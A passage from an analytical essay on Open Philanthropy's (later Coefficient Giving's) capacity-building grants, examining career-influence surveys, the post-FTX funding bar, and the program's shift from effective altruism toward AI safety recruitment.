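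Bergal's answer addresses the delay before a recruit becomes useful, but not the years of work lost if AI later makes that work obsolete. In the first invented case, the student has to work for more than six years before recruiting him is worth more than a year of research. If AI makes his work obsolete after three years, recruiting him is worth 0.48 years of research. But a program that gives ten students the same chance for the same year of effort is worth 4.8 years. Short timelines therefore favor programs that reach many people who can contribute quickly.

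### Can capacity building do harm?

The inequality also assumes that *R* is positive. In an appendix, Bergal listed ways it might not be: programs can misrepresent important ideas to the public, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. Her example of substantial harm was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Her best guess was that the good had outweighed the harm, but she chose not to discuss most of the opposing arguments. 80,000 Hours thinks that one bad impression rarely puts people off permanently, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

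The most discussed objection on LessWrong was that recruits may end up making AI more powerful. One commenter defended MATS with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people are advancing AI capabilities and 1,000 are working on safety, a program that adds 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. That is reassuring if the balance between the two groups is what matters. But the capabilities workforce also grows by 5%, and the better ratio may not make up for that if the main danger is that powerful AI will arrive too soon.

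The real split was much more favorable than 500 to 500. The same commenter cited a survey of MATS alumni in which 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 1.4% in capabilities. A later comment, apparently from someone at MATS, gave a lower ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. The writer guessed that one new safety researcher was enough to offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though nobody in the discussion had measured this. If the guess is right, even eight to one is excellent. Another commenter doubted the categories, since some safety research makes current systems more useful without helping to control much more capable ones.

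Another commenter went further and suggested that efforts to build a field around existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, the commenter argued, capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone thought this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies must also credit it with a community that has worried publicly about the danger for years and that others now turn to for ideas. His own complaint was that some programs undermine what others achieve. As a rough test, he asked whether a program mainly sends people where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or where they will be rewarded for helping others understand what is happening.

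Bergal agreed with Habryka about the credit. She did not think the movement had sped up AI enough to take away much useful preparation time, and she expected that without the movement people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She added that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that new programs can hardly accelerate it further. This last argument is a good defense of grants made in 2026, but it is weaker for the movement's early years, when far fewer people were trying to build such AI systems.

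## What evidence did it have that its grants changed careers?

The Capacity Building team's main evidence that its grants changed careers came from surveys in 2020 and 2023, in which it asked people in or near the field how they had got there. In 2026 Asya Bergal added nine career histories.

### Who answered in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey between September and November 2020. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to learn which community-building efforts had brought people into longtermist work, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

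The survey was by invitation only. Rose and Zabel asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who were doing or interested in longtermist work and whose careers looked unusually valuable. As a rough test, the adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being permanently barred from the field. Rose and Zabel also wanted people the advisers had become aware of since mid-2017, because they cared most about what had been working recently. Some advisers worked at organizations on the survey's list, and Rose acknowledged that this could have biased the results.

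Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded, or about 90%. That is a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took a typical respondent three hours, even with a $200 payment, so who was invited matters much more than who chose not to reply. Open Philanthropy reported that 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, a much larger poll of the movement.

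The team also gave each respondent a numerical weight for the expected value of their career, so one person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two with weights of 100. Several advisers helped set the weights, including the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which also voted on the size of grants to CEA and other large organizations. Rose admitted that ranking people this way felt weird and risky, and stressed that the weights were guesses. Dropping roughly the bottom 30% of respondents, about whom the team knew least, did not change the main results much.

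### Two ways of asking

The survey began with an open question. Respondents thought back over their lives since their early teens and listed whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. Then they picked the four most important items.

This produced 867 listings, some as specific as a conversation with a named person and others as broad as a supportive family. Open Philanthropy classed 45–50% of them as clearly related to effective altruism or to neighboring communities such as the rationalists. The rest had no clear connection to these communities, even though the people who gave them knew why Open Philanthropy was asking.

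Next came a list of 34 organizations, authors, books, groups and forums. Respondents rated how each had affected them, and Rose turned the ratings into "impact points":

| Rating | Points if it helped | Points if it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately | 3 | −3 |
| A lot (at most three items each) | 10 | −10 |

The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points affects the ranking. Suppose two people say that a fellowship helped them a lot and 15 say that a blog helped them slightly. The fellowship scores 20 points and the blog scores 15. If "a lot" were worth five points instead of 10, the fellowship would score 10 and rank below the blog.

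Respondents also named the three items on the list that had helped them most, and Rose counted how many people mentioned each item anywhere in their open answers. This gave her four measures, two from open questions and two from the list.

The two kinds of question gave different results. Effective altruism groups came first or tied for first on the open questions, but fourth or seventh when respondents worked from the list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th on the open questions to first or second on the list. Rose suggested mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's high ranking on the list. Respondents may have been crediting it for paying for other items there, and they knew that it could see their names.

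Rose also looked closely at the answers of 50 respondents. About a fifth of them had named one organization, author or group among their four most important influences of any kind, but ranked a different one above it when choosing from the list, so at least one of the two answers had to be wrong. Rose suspected that people who are asked whether an organization helped them sometimes answer whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten. Rose could not tell which kind of question was more accurate and recommended giving all four measures about equal weight.

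### What the 2020 respondents credited

Several names did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, CEA (mostly for its conferences), effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. OpenAI did very well only when Rose applied the weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and credit their employer. A reader who thinks work at AI companies does more harm than good would want to count some of those answers as negative.

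University groups received most of the points that went to groups. Respondents had been involved with 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points, or 53% with weights, according to Rose. These groups had a head start, since some at other top universities began only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that running a group had deepened their commitment, but students who are already committed are also more likely to run one.

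Respondents spread the credit more evenly than the team had expected. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought that a few efforts might have had more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. Instead, the best of the 34 influences earned about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. This was a reason to fund a range of programs instead of just one or two. But the list consisted of influences that the team already expected to matter, so it was unlikely to include many failures. The scores also didn't account for cost, so an organization with 40 times as many points as another would be no better a use of money if its budget was also 40 times as large.

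### How the team used the results

Rose described the survey as one input to grantmaking among many. Zabel gave it a larger role in March 2022, when she wrote that the survey and some unpublished analysis suggested that past grants were mostly recruiting promising people at reasonable rates. Enough people doing work her advisers valued had credited the team's grantees, including in answer to open questions. This was one of her reasons for scrutinizing grants less.

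The survey supports only part of this. Rose thought that most of the impacts it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018, before Zabel took over the program in early 2019. The survey was therefore good evidence that several long-standing grantees had mattered to people the funder admired, but it provided almost no evidence about the scholarships and open calls that the team was starting by 2022. Because the published scores did not account for cost, the evidence for "reasonable rates" must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the unpublished analysis.

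### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Bergal published a short summary in 2026, with far less detail than Rose had given about the first survey.

Respondents answered another open question about the four most important influences on their current career path. Sixty percent (about 197 people) named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The table gives some of the individual results.

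| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood's machine learning bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, as MATS was then called | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

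These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because the question had changed from impact to career path and the respondents were a different group.

Bergal warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves. This could easily inflate the 60%. If half the respondents came from such organizations and 80% of them named a funded program, while only 40% of the others did, the overall figure would be 60%, but the 40% would be a better guide to the field. Bergal did not report how many people came from each source. She also thought respondents might have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking. She wrote that her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she did not publish a corrected figure.

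80,000 Hours already cites the survey without its caveats about sourcing and priming. It tells readers that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific field-building project, and uses the figure to show that field-building works. 80,000 Hours itself came second in the survey. Many of the projects at the top of Bergal's table were effective altruist ones that did much more than build a single field.

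### Would they have come anyway?

Even a perfectly representative survey of this kind would leave out people who didn't enter the field. If ten students from a university with a student group went on to work on catastrophic risks, and six did from a similar university without one, the best estimate of the group's effect would be four careers. Yet all ten might sincerely name the group as a top influence, and the survey wouldn't show that six students at the other university entered the field without one.

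To estimate the four, the team would have needed a comparison, for example between people whom a program narrowly accepted and people whom it narrowly rejected. The 2020 survey partly provided one by asking respondents to compare themselves with their peers. It also asked whether something else would have had the same effect, but none of Rose's four measures used the answers to that question, which is hard for anyone to answer about their own life.

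The surveys also miss people a program put off. If the same group drove away three students who would otherwise have entered the field, its net effect would be one career, but those three would almost certainly never receive a questionnaire. Rose acknowledged that the data was primarily about success stories. In the 2020 answers, harmful effects made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. Organizations and writings associated with the rationalists got negative reactions more often than the others, even when their overall scores were high. Some of the people who stayed had these reactions, so others may well have left because of them.

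This problem particularly affects the evidence on high-school outreach. In 2020 the median respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, but thought 16 would have been the best age. Rose knew that people might be projecting their present beliefs onto their younger selves, but still thought the answers meaningfully supported reaching high-school students. But respondents were by definition people whom these ideas suited. Someone who found the ideas upsetting or dull as a teenager would not have been surveyed, and so could not have recommended a later age.

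Other errors understate the programs' effects. With only four places to fill, respondents will leave out many programs that helped them a little. They may also credit a person they would never have met without a program. On the 2020 measure that allowed the comparison, conversations and other direct contact with specific people got about 30% of the credit, and organizations got about 40%. When someone named career coaching from 80,000 Hours, Rose usually split the credit equally between the organization and the coach. A funder could reasonably claim some of the coach's half too.

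So the surveys are fairly good evidence that people commonly reached this work partly through the funded programs. But they don't measure the counterfactual share that the multiplier argument depends on, and the 60% figure is not an estimate of it.

### Nine career histories

Bergal could not share individual survey answers, so for her 2026 article she asked nine people whose work she thought was valuable how they had come to do it. She said the selection was somewhat cherry-picked. Two of the nine worked for Coefficient Giving, and others worked for organizations that her team funds. For most of them, she published a summary written by the AI model Claude and the person's own account of what had mattered most.

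Some of the nine estimated how much difference a program had made, which makes their stories more useful than the percentages in that respect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the company definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he developed his research plans and met early team members. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped things up by about six months, though it also led to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, whom Bergal quoted separately, thought he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much sooner. A survey could record each of these influences the same way, as one place in a respondent's top four, even though six months is only 2.5% of a 20-year career.

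Other accounts show how hard it is to isolate a cause. Neel Nanda, who does research at Google DeepMind, had read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, attended a rationality camp and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was sure about it, and put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had not dared to contact. Then the pandemic made a master's degree unappealing. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. If any of these things had gone differently, he might be a trader today, or he might have reached the same job by another route.

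Chance comes up often in these stories. Max Nadeau, the other Coefficient Giving grantmaker among the nine, called his attendance at a workshop in 2022 "extremely random". It led to a teaching job at a Redwood bootcamp and then an internship there. Adam Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood to a conversation with its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, in a hot tub at a student retreat. Bergal uses such stories to argue that deliberate efforts can reliably change careers. The stories fit that view if organizers can't predict which conversation will matter but can arrange many. Testing it would also require hearing from people who went to the same retreats and then took jobs in other fields, such as finance.

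### Why did so few people name the AI programs?

The most popular answers in 2023 included 80,000 Hours and the EA Global conferences, which both came out of effective altruism. Redwood's bootcamps, SERI MATS and the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course together got 18 mentions, fewer than a quarter as many as university groups. Yet in these years the team was giving a growing share of its money to work on particular causes, chiefly AI, which on a simple reading of the survey meant turning away from what had worked.

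Time is probably part of the explanation. Bergal says the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when the AI programs were new. In the 2020 survey, half the respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas by 2015, and Rose estimated that the advisers usually took another two to four years to notice them. At that pace, the advisers would not have noticed most people who first encountered AI safety through a 2022 course until 2024 or later. Some careers start faster, as when Hobbhahn founded Apollo soon after joining MATS in early 2023, but a survey that year could include only the fastest cases.

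The AI programs were also small, and a small program can be very effective without many people naming it. Suppose, using invented totals, that university groups had reached 10,000 students and a fellowship had trained 200 people. If 82 survey respondents named the groups and six named the fellowship, that would be 0.8% of the students and 3% of the fellows. Bergal did not publish the real totals, so her data can't show which kind of program did more per participant or per dollar.

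The categories also hide some of the AI work, because Bergal put all university groups in one row, including those about AI safety. Kaufman joined a reading group that used the AI Safety Fundamentals course but was run by the Harvard AI safety group, so he might well have named that group instead of the course. Three of the nine people in Bergal's stories came through Harvard's AI safety community, and none of the three mentions an effective altruism group. Some of the 25% who credited university groups should therefore be counted under AI safety, but nobody outside the team can tell how many.

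It's also possible that effective altruism really was better at finding people. The survey results are compatible with this, but the way the team chose respondents would have tilted them in the same direction. A funder that finds respondents through its own contacts and grantees will tend to miss people such as a machine learning professor who came to worry about AI without meeting an effective altruist.

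The two kinds of program sometimes complement each other. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranked his university's effective altruism group as the most important influence on his career, ahead of MATS itself. The group introduced him to AI safety, and MATS later gave him the time and contacts to work on it. If many careers go this way, a funder that moves money from groups like this one to programs like MATS may get good results for a few years, until fewer people arrive who are ready for those programs.

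Bergal thinks the way people come to AI safety has changed since the survey. Before 2023, she writes, many more people doing valuable work in the field had come to it through effective altruism, whereas now people more often encounter AI safety directly. She advises against assuming that the same programs would be as effective today, but she still believes in the same kinds of program, such as student groups, retreats and conferences. Among other projects, she would like to see a large conference for newcomers, similar to EA Global but about AI risk. This assumes that EA Global worked because it brought newcomers together with experienced people, and that effective altruism itself was not essential. The surveys can't be used to test this, because hardly anyone in them had been to a large newcomers' conference about AI alone.

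## How did the program become one about catastrophic risks, and mainly AI?

The idea of recruiting people specifically for AI safety predated the crisis that hit the program in November 2022. In March of that year, Claire Zabel listed five kinds of project that the Capacity Building team might spend tens of millions of dollars more on if it hired the right people. The first was bringing people directly into AI safety research, through courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals or AI safety groups at universities. The others were better books and videos, support for the rationalist community, outreach beyond the English-speaking West, and advertising for good existing material.

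Zabel presented all five as additions. The team expected its budget to keep growing, so it could pay for more AI safety courses without cutting funding for effective altruism groups. Over the next four years, AI went from one item on this list to the team's main focus. Open Philanthropy gave a fairly full explanation of why it wanted to spend more on catastrophic risks, but said much less about why this team moved from effective altruism toward AI.

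### The pause after FTX

Before FTX collapsed, its founder's Future Fund had quickly become a major supporter of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX and had never received any from it. But many of the Future Fund's grantees would now need another funder, and Open Philanthropy's assets had shrunk, partly because Meta's stock price had fallen. The number of longtermist projects seeking funding was also growing.

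Open Philanthropy therefore paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth while it decided how far to raise its funding bar. It honored existing commitments and still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar. The pause lasted less than two months. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) reported on January 30 that the pause had ended about a month earlier and described how he had set the new bar.

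The leader of each longtermist team ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, roughly by expected impact per dollar. Karnofsky merged the rankings, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and included some grants by funders associated with FTX. Different parts of one grant could have different ranks. The first $1 million for a project might rank far above the next $1 million, since extra money usually achieves less as a project grows.

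Once a funder has such a list, its budget determines the bar. The funder works down from the top until the money runs out, and the last grant it can afford is the worst one it should accept.

To choose a budget, Karnofsky estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. If capital *C* earns a yearly return *r* after inflation, and the funder spends the same amount every year for *n* years, that amount is

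*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

With a 5% return, a funder could spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years before running out, or 5.5% for 50 years. Karnofsky did not consider the difference huge. He also had to guess longtermism's share of the capital, and assumed 30–50%, although it had received only about 30% of the funding so far. For a hypothetical funder with $10 billion, these ranges give a longtermist budget of about $165 million to $400 million a year. Karnofsky chose a spending level about half as high as the one that would exhaust the capital in about 20 years.

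He then divided the ranked grants into tiers:

| Rank of past grants | Share of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over 18 months | Treatment under the new bar |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | about 40% | Fund |
| Tier 5 | about 30% | Fund under some conditions, such as a quick investigation |
| Below tier 5 | about 30% | Do not fund |

Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the past spending would have qualified, but he still expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise. For example, a funder that drops 45 of every 100 grants but finds 50 better ones among another donor's former grantees makes more grants than before. When a reader asked whether a wave of projects would lose their funding, Karnofsky said he expected more discontinuations than usual, though Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organizations time to plan.

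He called the exercise "very messy" and said the final choice relied heavily on intuition. He had tried more formal estimates of value per dollar but never trusted them enough to act on them when they disagreed with informal judgment.

The higher bar applied to AI, biosecurity and community building alike, so it doesn't by itself explain a move from effective altruism to AI. It would have shifted funding toward AI if AI grants ranked higher, but Karnofsky did not publish the rankings, though several readers asked him to. One, who worked on starting new charities, said it was harder to start organizations that would depend on Open Philanthropy without knowing where the longtermist bar was. Another reader feared that a public list would divide the community into first-class and second-class organizations, even though it ranked particular grants. The heads of Lightcone and Rethink Priorities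 were happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their organizations' tiers.

Open Philanthropy identified one community grant that fell below the new bar. The grant had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an Oxford venue for workshops and conferences, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024) wrote that the building had seen meaningful use, but that Open Philanthropy would not have funded the purchase under the new bar. Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell the building.

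### More money for catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy also began to reconsider how it divided its money between catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing. It set a goal of roughly doubling its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could do so without lowering the new bar.

One reason was the loss of FTX's future donations. Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars. Berger assumed that a field's total benefit grows with the logarithm of its funding, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. Suppose a field expects $35 billion, including $20 billion from one donor. If that donor disappears, the total falls to $15 billion and the next dollar becomes 35/15, or about 2.3, times as valuable. Berger said Open Philanthropy's forecast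 of funding for catastrophic risks had fallen by more than half, so by this reasoning the value of the next dollar had more than doubled. FTX was never really going to give those billions, so the collapse mostly corrected a forecast that had made catastrophic-risk grants look less valuable than they were.

The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets favored catastrophic risks for a different reason. Most of its global health grants had similar estimated value per dollar, and many were only just above the bar, so a small rise in the bar could rule out a lot of them. Catastrophic-risk grants varied much more, so the best ones would still pass easily.

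Berger also cited the surge in public interest in AI's dangers, governments' greater willingness to act on them, and how little other philanthropic money was going to the problem. Finally, he estimated that the pool of catastrophic-risk projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, although there were early signs that this growth was slowing.

Berger wrote in March 2024 that grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not yet increased much and that the 2023 expansion had been mainly in staff. Between 2019 and 2022, spending in this area had grown more than sevenfold while program staff had only doubled. In *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks teams* (2023), the funder said it had turned down potentially promising opportunities because it lacked the time to investigate them. It also thought its grantmaking had become relatively more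 important, because booming interest in AI risk had produced more projects to consider while the field had less total money.

### The rebalancing of August 2023

The Capacity Building team still had to decide how to divide its own budget. In August 2023 it said it expected to spend a larger share on field-building for particular longtermist causes and a smaller share on building the effective altruism community. It still planned to invest meaningfully in effective altruism, and was uncertain how large the change would be.

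With the word "proportionally," the statement was compatible with either a cut or an increase in effective altruism funding. For example, a team that spends 70% of a $60 million budget on effective altruism spends $42 million on it. If the budget grows to $100 million and the share falls to 50%, that amount rises to $50 million. The statement covered biosecurity as well as AI.

The team made the statement in a report on a working group of staff from several organizations, most of whom favored a shift of this kind. It added that the move was already underway independently of the group. The move could still have been a response to FTX's collapse, because the group formed in March 2023, four months after the collapse, and the team could have started rebalancing in, for example, January.

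### Three new names

The team and its division both had new names by the end of September 2023, more than two years before the organization changed its name. The team still used its old name in August, so it probably adopted the new one publicly in the following weeks.

| | Old name | New name | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | September 29, 2023 |
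| Division | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | September 26, 2023 |
| Organization | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 18, 2025 |

The date for the division comes from the title of a hiring announcement in Open Philanthropy's list of publications. The grants database doesn't show when the change happened, because Open Philanthropy also applied the team's new name to old grants.

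In a footnote to Berger's 2024 review, Open Philanthropy explained why it renamed the division. It thought that risks from AI and biology could threaten many people's lives in the near future, so they were not only long-term problems. This is a good reason to stop calling these risks "longtermist", but it doesn't explain why the team also dropped "effective altruism" from its name.

Some people suspected another motive. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), Barnes noted that several organizations had recently stopped using the word "longtermism", and guessed that they had done so almost entirely for public relations. He expected the new language to attract more money and people to work on catastrophic risks, but he thought it a little deceptive to give people one reason for doing something while privately having another. He also worried that the new names would leave out some of what longtermists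 care about.

A disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone are both global catastrophes, but many longtermists think the second is enormously worse because it also prevents every future generation from existing. Longtermists may also want to make a surviving civilization much better, which preventing catastrophes doesn't do by itself, and a funder that took its new name literally might neglect efforts to improve it.

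Another commenter, who worked on technical AI safety, objected that Barnes had assumed everyone doing the work was a longtermist. The commenter was not one, and saw the new language as a way to build a broader coalition rather than a disguise. A researcher who tested messages for organizations in the movement doubted that anyone knew which language was better for public relations. The researcher knew of no study comparing them, and said such tests often gave surprising results.

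Zabel also replied that for her the change was not mostly about public relations, and pointed out that she had drafted her argument in summer 2022, before FTX collapsed. She thought many people doing outreach were really trying to interest others in catastrophic risks or AI, and used the language of effective altruism and longtermism largely out of habit. She had since come to expect transformative AI sooner, which had moved her substantially toward the term "global catastrophic risk".

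### Changes in leadership

The leadership changed during the same period as the names. Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in July 2023 to work on AI safety full-time, leaving Berger as sole chief executive. In early 2024 Berger made Howie Lempel the interim head of the catastrophic-risks division. Lempel had led Open Philanthropy's first work on these risks in 2014 and had later run 80,000 Hours and the British half of Effective Ventures, both of which Open Philanthropy funded.

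Open Philanthropy announced Lempel's appointment together with Zabel's departure from the Capacity Building team. The announcement is undated but must be from the first seven weeks of 2024, because it says that Lempel joined at the beginning of the year and invites applications for another job through February 18. For about a year, Zabel had been looking for a chance to step back, and the team's growth had made this possible. She stayed at Open Philanthropy and continued to oversee its biosecurity team. Eli Rose, who had run the 2020 survey, became a program officer and interim leader during the search for a permanent one. He still leads the team, and Coefficient Giving now lists him as program director.

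There is no sign that Zabel left because she disagreed with the rebalancing. She had made much of the case for it, and by November 2025 she was leading a new team for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrived soon.

According to the same announcement, Zachary Robinson, who had launched the global health community program in 2022, had become chief executive of CEA. By late 2025 Lempel no longer headed the catastrophic-risks division. Emily Oehlsen, who had run global health and wellbeing, was leading it with George Rosenfeld.

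### Which causes do the documents support?

The loss of FTX's money clearly caused the pause and contributed to the higher bar. It was also one of Berger's reasons for giving catastrophic risks more of Open Philanthropy's money. Its effect on the balance between effective altruism and AI has to be inferred. When Zabel made her list in March 2022, the team could expand AI recruitment without cutting anything else. Once money was tighter, an AI safety course and an effective altruism group were more likely to compete for the same dollars. The shortage may therefore have led the team to plan AI work as a replacement for effective altruism work instead of an addition to it, though no one at Open Philanthropy described it that way.

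There is also evidence that damage to effective altruism's reputation played a part. After FTX collapsed, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that the movement had either encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or given him a convenient way to rationalize it (Fortune, 2022). The 2023 working group met partly because of FTX, and its members judged the damage to be meaningful but not catastrophic. Berger thought he had been wrong not to object to the Wytham Abbey grant, because the building became a symbol of hypocrisy and harmed people who had nothing to do with it. He also wanted to explore having "a little more independence" from the community and its brand. But he wrote this in March 2024, about six months after the renaming, so it is weak evidence of why Open Philanthropy chose the new names. Zabel's "not mostly" is also consistent with public relations having been a lesser reason.

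There is better evidence that public attention to AI had an effect. ChatGPT came out less than a month after FTX collapsed, and the funder credited the boom that followed with creating more projects to fund. The boom probably also made it easier to recruit people directly into AI safety. In 2015 an organizer might have needed several weeks of philosophy to explain why anyone should worry about AI. By 2023 many students had used a chatbot and read warnings from well-known scientists, so an organizer could start with the problem.

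The only cause the team's leader named for changing her mind since 2022 was staff views on AI timelines. When Zabel revised her 2022 argument for publication in 2023, she added that AI progress and public awareness of it now seemed more important than the other developments she had listed. Continued progress led Berger to expect AI to transform the world more than he had thought, and made preventing bad outcomes seem more important to him, though some of his colleagues had already expected breakthroughs like those of the previous two years. Shorter timelines also favor AI-specific programs because a student who first spends a year learning about effective altruism has less time left to work on AI.

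These are people's own accounts of their reasons, and Zabel was answering someone who had just suggested a less flattering one. But her 2022 list and her draft from that summer both predate FTX's collapse, so it's hard to believe that the collapse gave her the idea. Most likely, the team's leader already favored more direct recruitment, progress in AI strengthened her view, and the events of November 2022 made the change faster or larger, though the documents don't show by how much. Good Ventures' decision to leave several areas can't have been the original cause, because it came in 2024, when the rebalancing and the new names were already public.

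### Where the team sits now

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programs into funds that other donors could join, as *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains. Coefficient Giving says that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Each fund got its own page and selection of featured grants, in place of one central database. This makes it harder for outsiders to track shifts of money between areas.

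Coefficient Giving's job notice from that month, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, listed capacity building as a separate part of the catastrophic-risks division, alongside biosecurity, forecasting and the AI program, Navigating Transformative AI. A 2026 notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, listed only two main areas, biosecurity and Navigating Transformative AI. Capacity building was now part of Navigating Transformative AI, together with technical research, governance, and Zabel's projects for short timelines. Coefficient Giving told applicants that timelines to transformative AI appeared to be shortening. It described the Capacity Building team's task as strengthening AI research fields and the broader community working on catastrophic risks, and added that much of the whole division's impact so far had come from the team's earlier work.

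The team's open calls are divided in a similar way. According to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*, the team replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new ones. One covers programs and events on catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics, and the other is only for AI. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists fields from technical alignment and information security to the economics of AI, but says the AI call is not mainly for direct work in them.

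Effective altruism now falls under a separate fund, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, which pays for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Coefficient Giving names Rose as the fund's team member, so the Capacity Building team apparently works on both this fund and the AI one. The fund's page lists more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, presumably including many made before the funds existed. The fund supports academic research, career transitions, and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement and other networks that direct people and money toward reducing catastrophic risks.

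## Should people be recruited through effective altruism or through specific causes?

By 2023 the Capacity Building team was moving from recruiting through effective altruism toward recruiting for particular causes, and people at the movement's main organizations disagreed about how far this shift should go.

In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023), Arden Koehler, who worked at 80,000 Hours, gave seven reasons for spending more on particular fields and four for continuing to spend heavily on effective altruism itself. Koehler took effective altruism itself to mean a community built around the basic ideas, which backs a cause only as long as it looks like the best way to do good.

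### The case for causes

People can believe that AI is dangerous without sharing effective altruists' other beliefs. One commenter on *Update on cause area focus working group* thought it was bad for AI safety to be "hidden behind donating 10% and going vegan". The commenter thought this was also bad for effective altruism, because AI safety needed its own institutions and events and was crowding out everything else.

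Koehler considered this kind of argument strong. AI safety was going mainstream, pandemic risk had partly done so, and many people in the movement now had enough expertise to build these fields directly. Koehler also gave weight to growing confidence about which problems matter most, since a community that keeps asking which cause is best is less useful to people who already know the answer. Koehler thought short AI timelines, if people were right to expect them, were another strong reason to recruit directly into a cause, but only into AI.

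Koehler thought the damage to effective altruism's reputation after FTX was a real reason to shift toward recruiting through specific causes, but not a strong one. Insiders might be inferring too much from headlines and Twitter, and as far as Koehler knew, measures such as conference applications were holding up fairly well.

Niel Bowerman, a colleague at 80,000 Hours, worried that in a broad movement, bad publicity in one area would spread to the others, and that putting causes side by side drew attention to the claim that some are more important than others. People who said only that they were trying to make AI go well might avoid that argument. Koehler replied that the argument was worth having, and suspected that some people had become less willing to face criticism after being harshly criticized over FTX. Koehler also didn't expect separate fields to be much better at keeping out the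 next Sam Bankman-Fried, since someone attracted by huge stakes and ambition could just as easily join a movement to stop a catastrophic pandemic.

Openness, which Koehler's list did not include, became one of the most contested subjects in later discussions. If an organizer mainly wants to find AI safety researchers but advertises a general discussion about doing good, a student who came to talk about poverty may later feel misled. Recruiting openly for AI safety avoids this problem.

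### The case for effective altruism

Koehler's first reason for keeping effective altruism was that people find it much harder to ask whether a whole field is a good idea when everyone around them has already committed to it. A reader who worked on a research team at Founders Pledge agreed, arguing that an organization devoted to one cause will rarely announce that the cause has become less important, because fundraising always gives it a reason to say the opposite.

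Effective altruists can also switch causes. Robinson (2024) reports in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that 42% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey prioritized a different cause from the one they had favored when they joined. Koehler feared that people recruited directly into separate fields would mostly stay in them, so any mistake in how people were first divided among fields would last.

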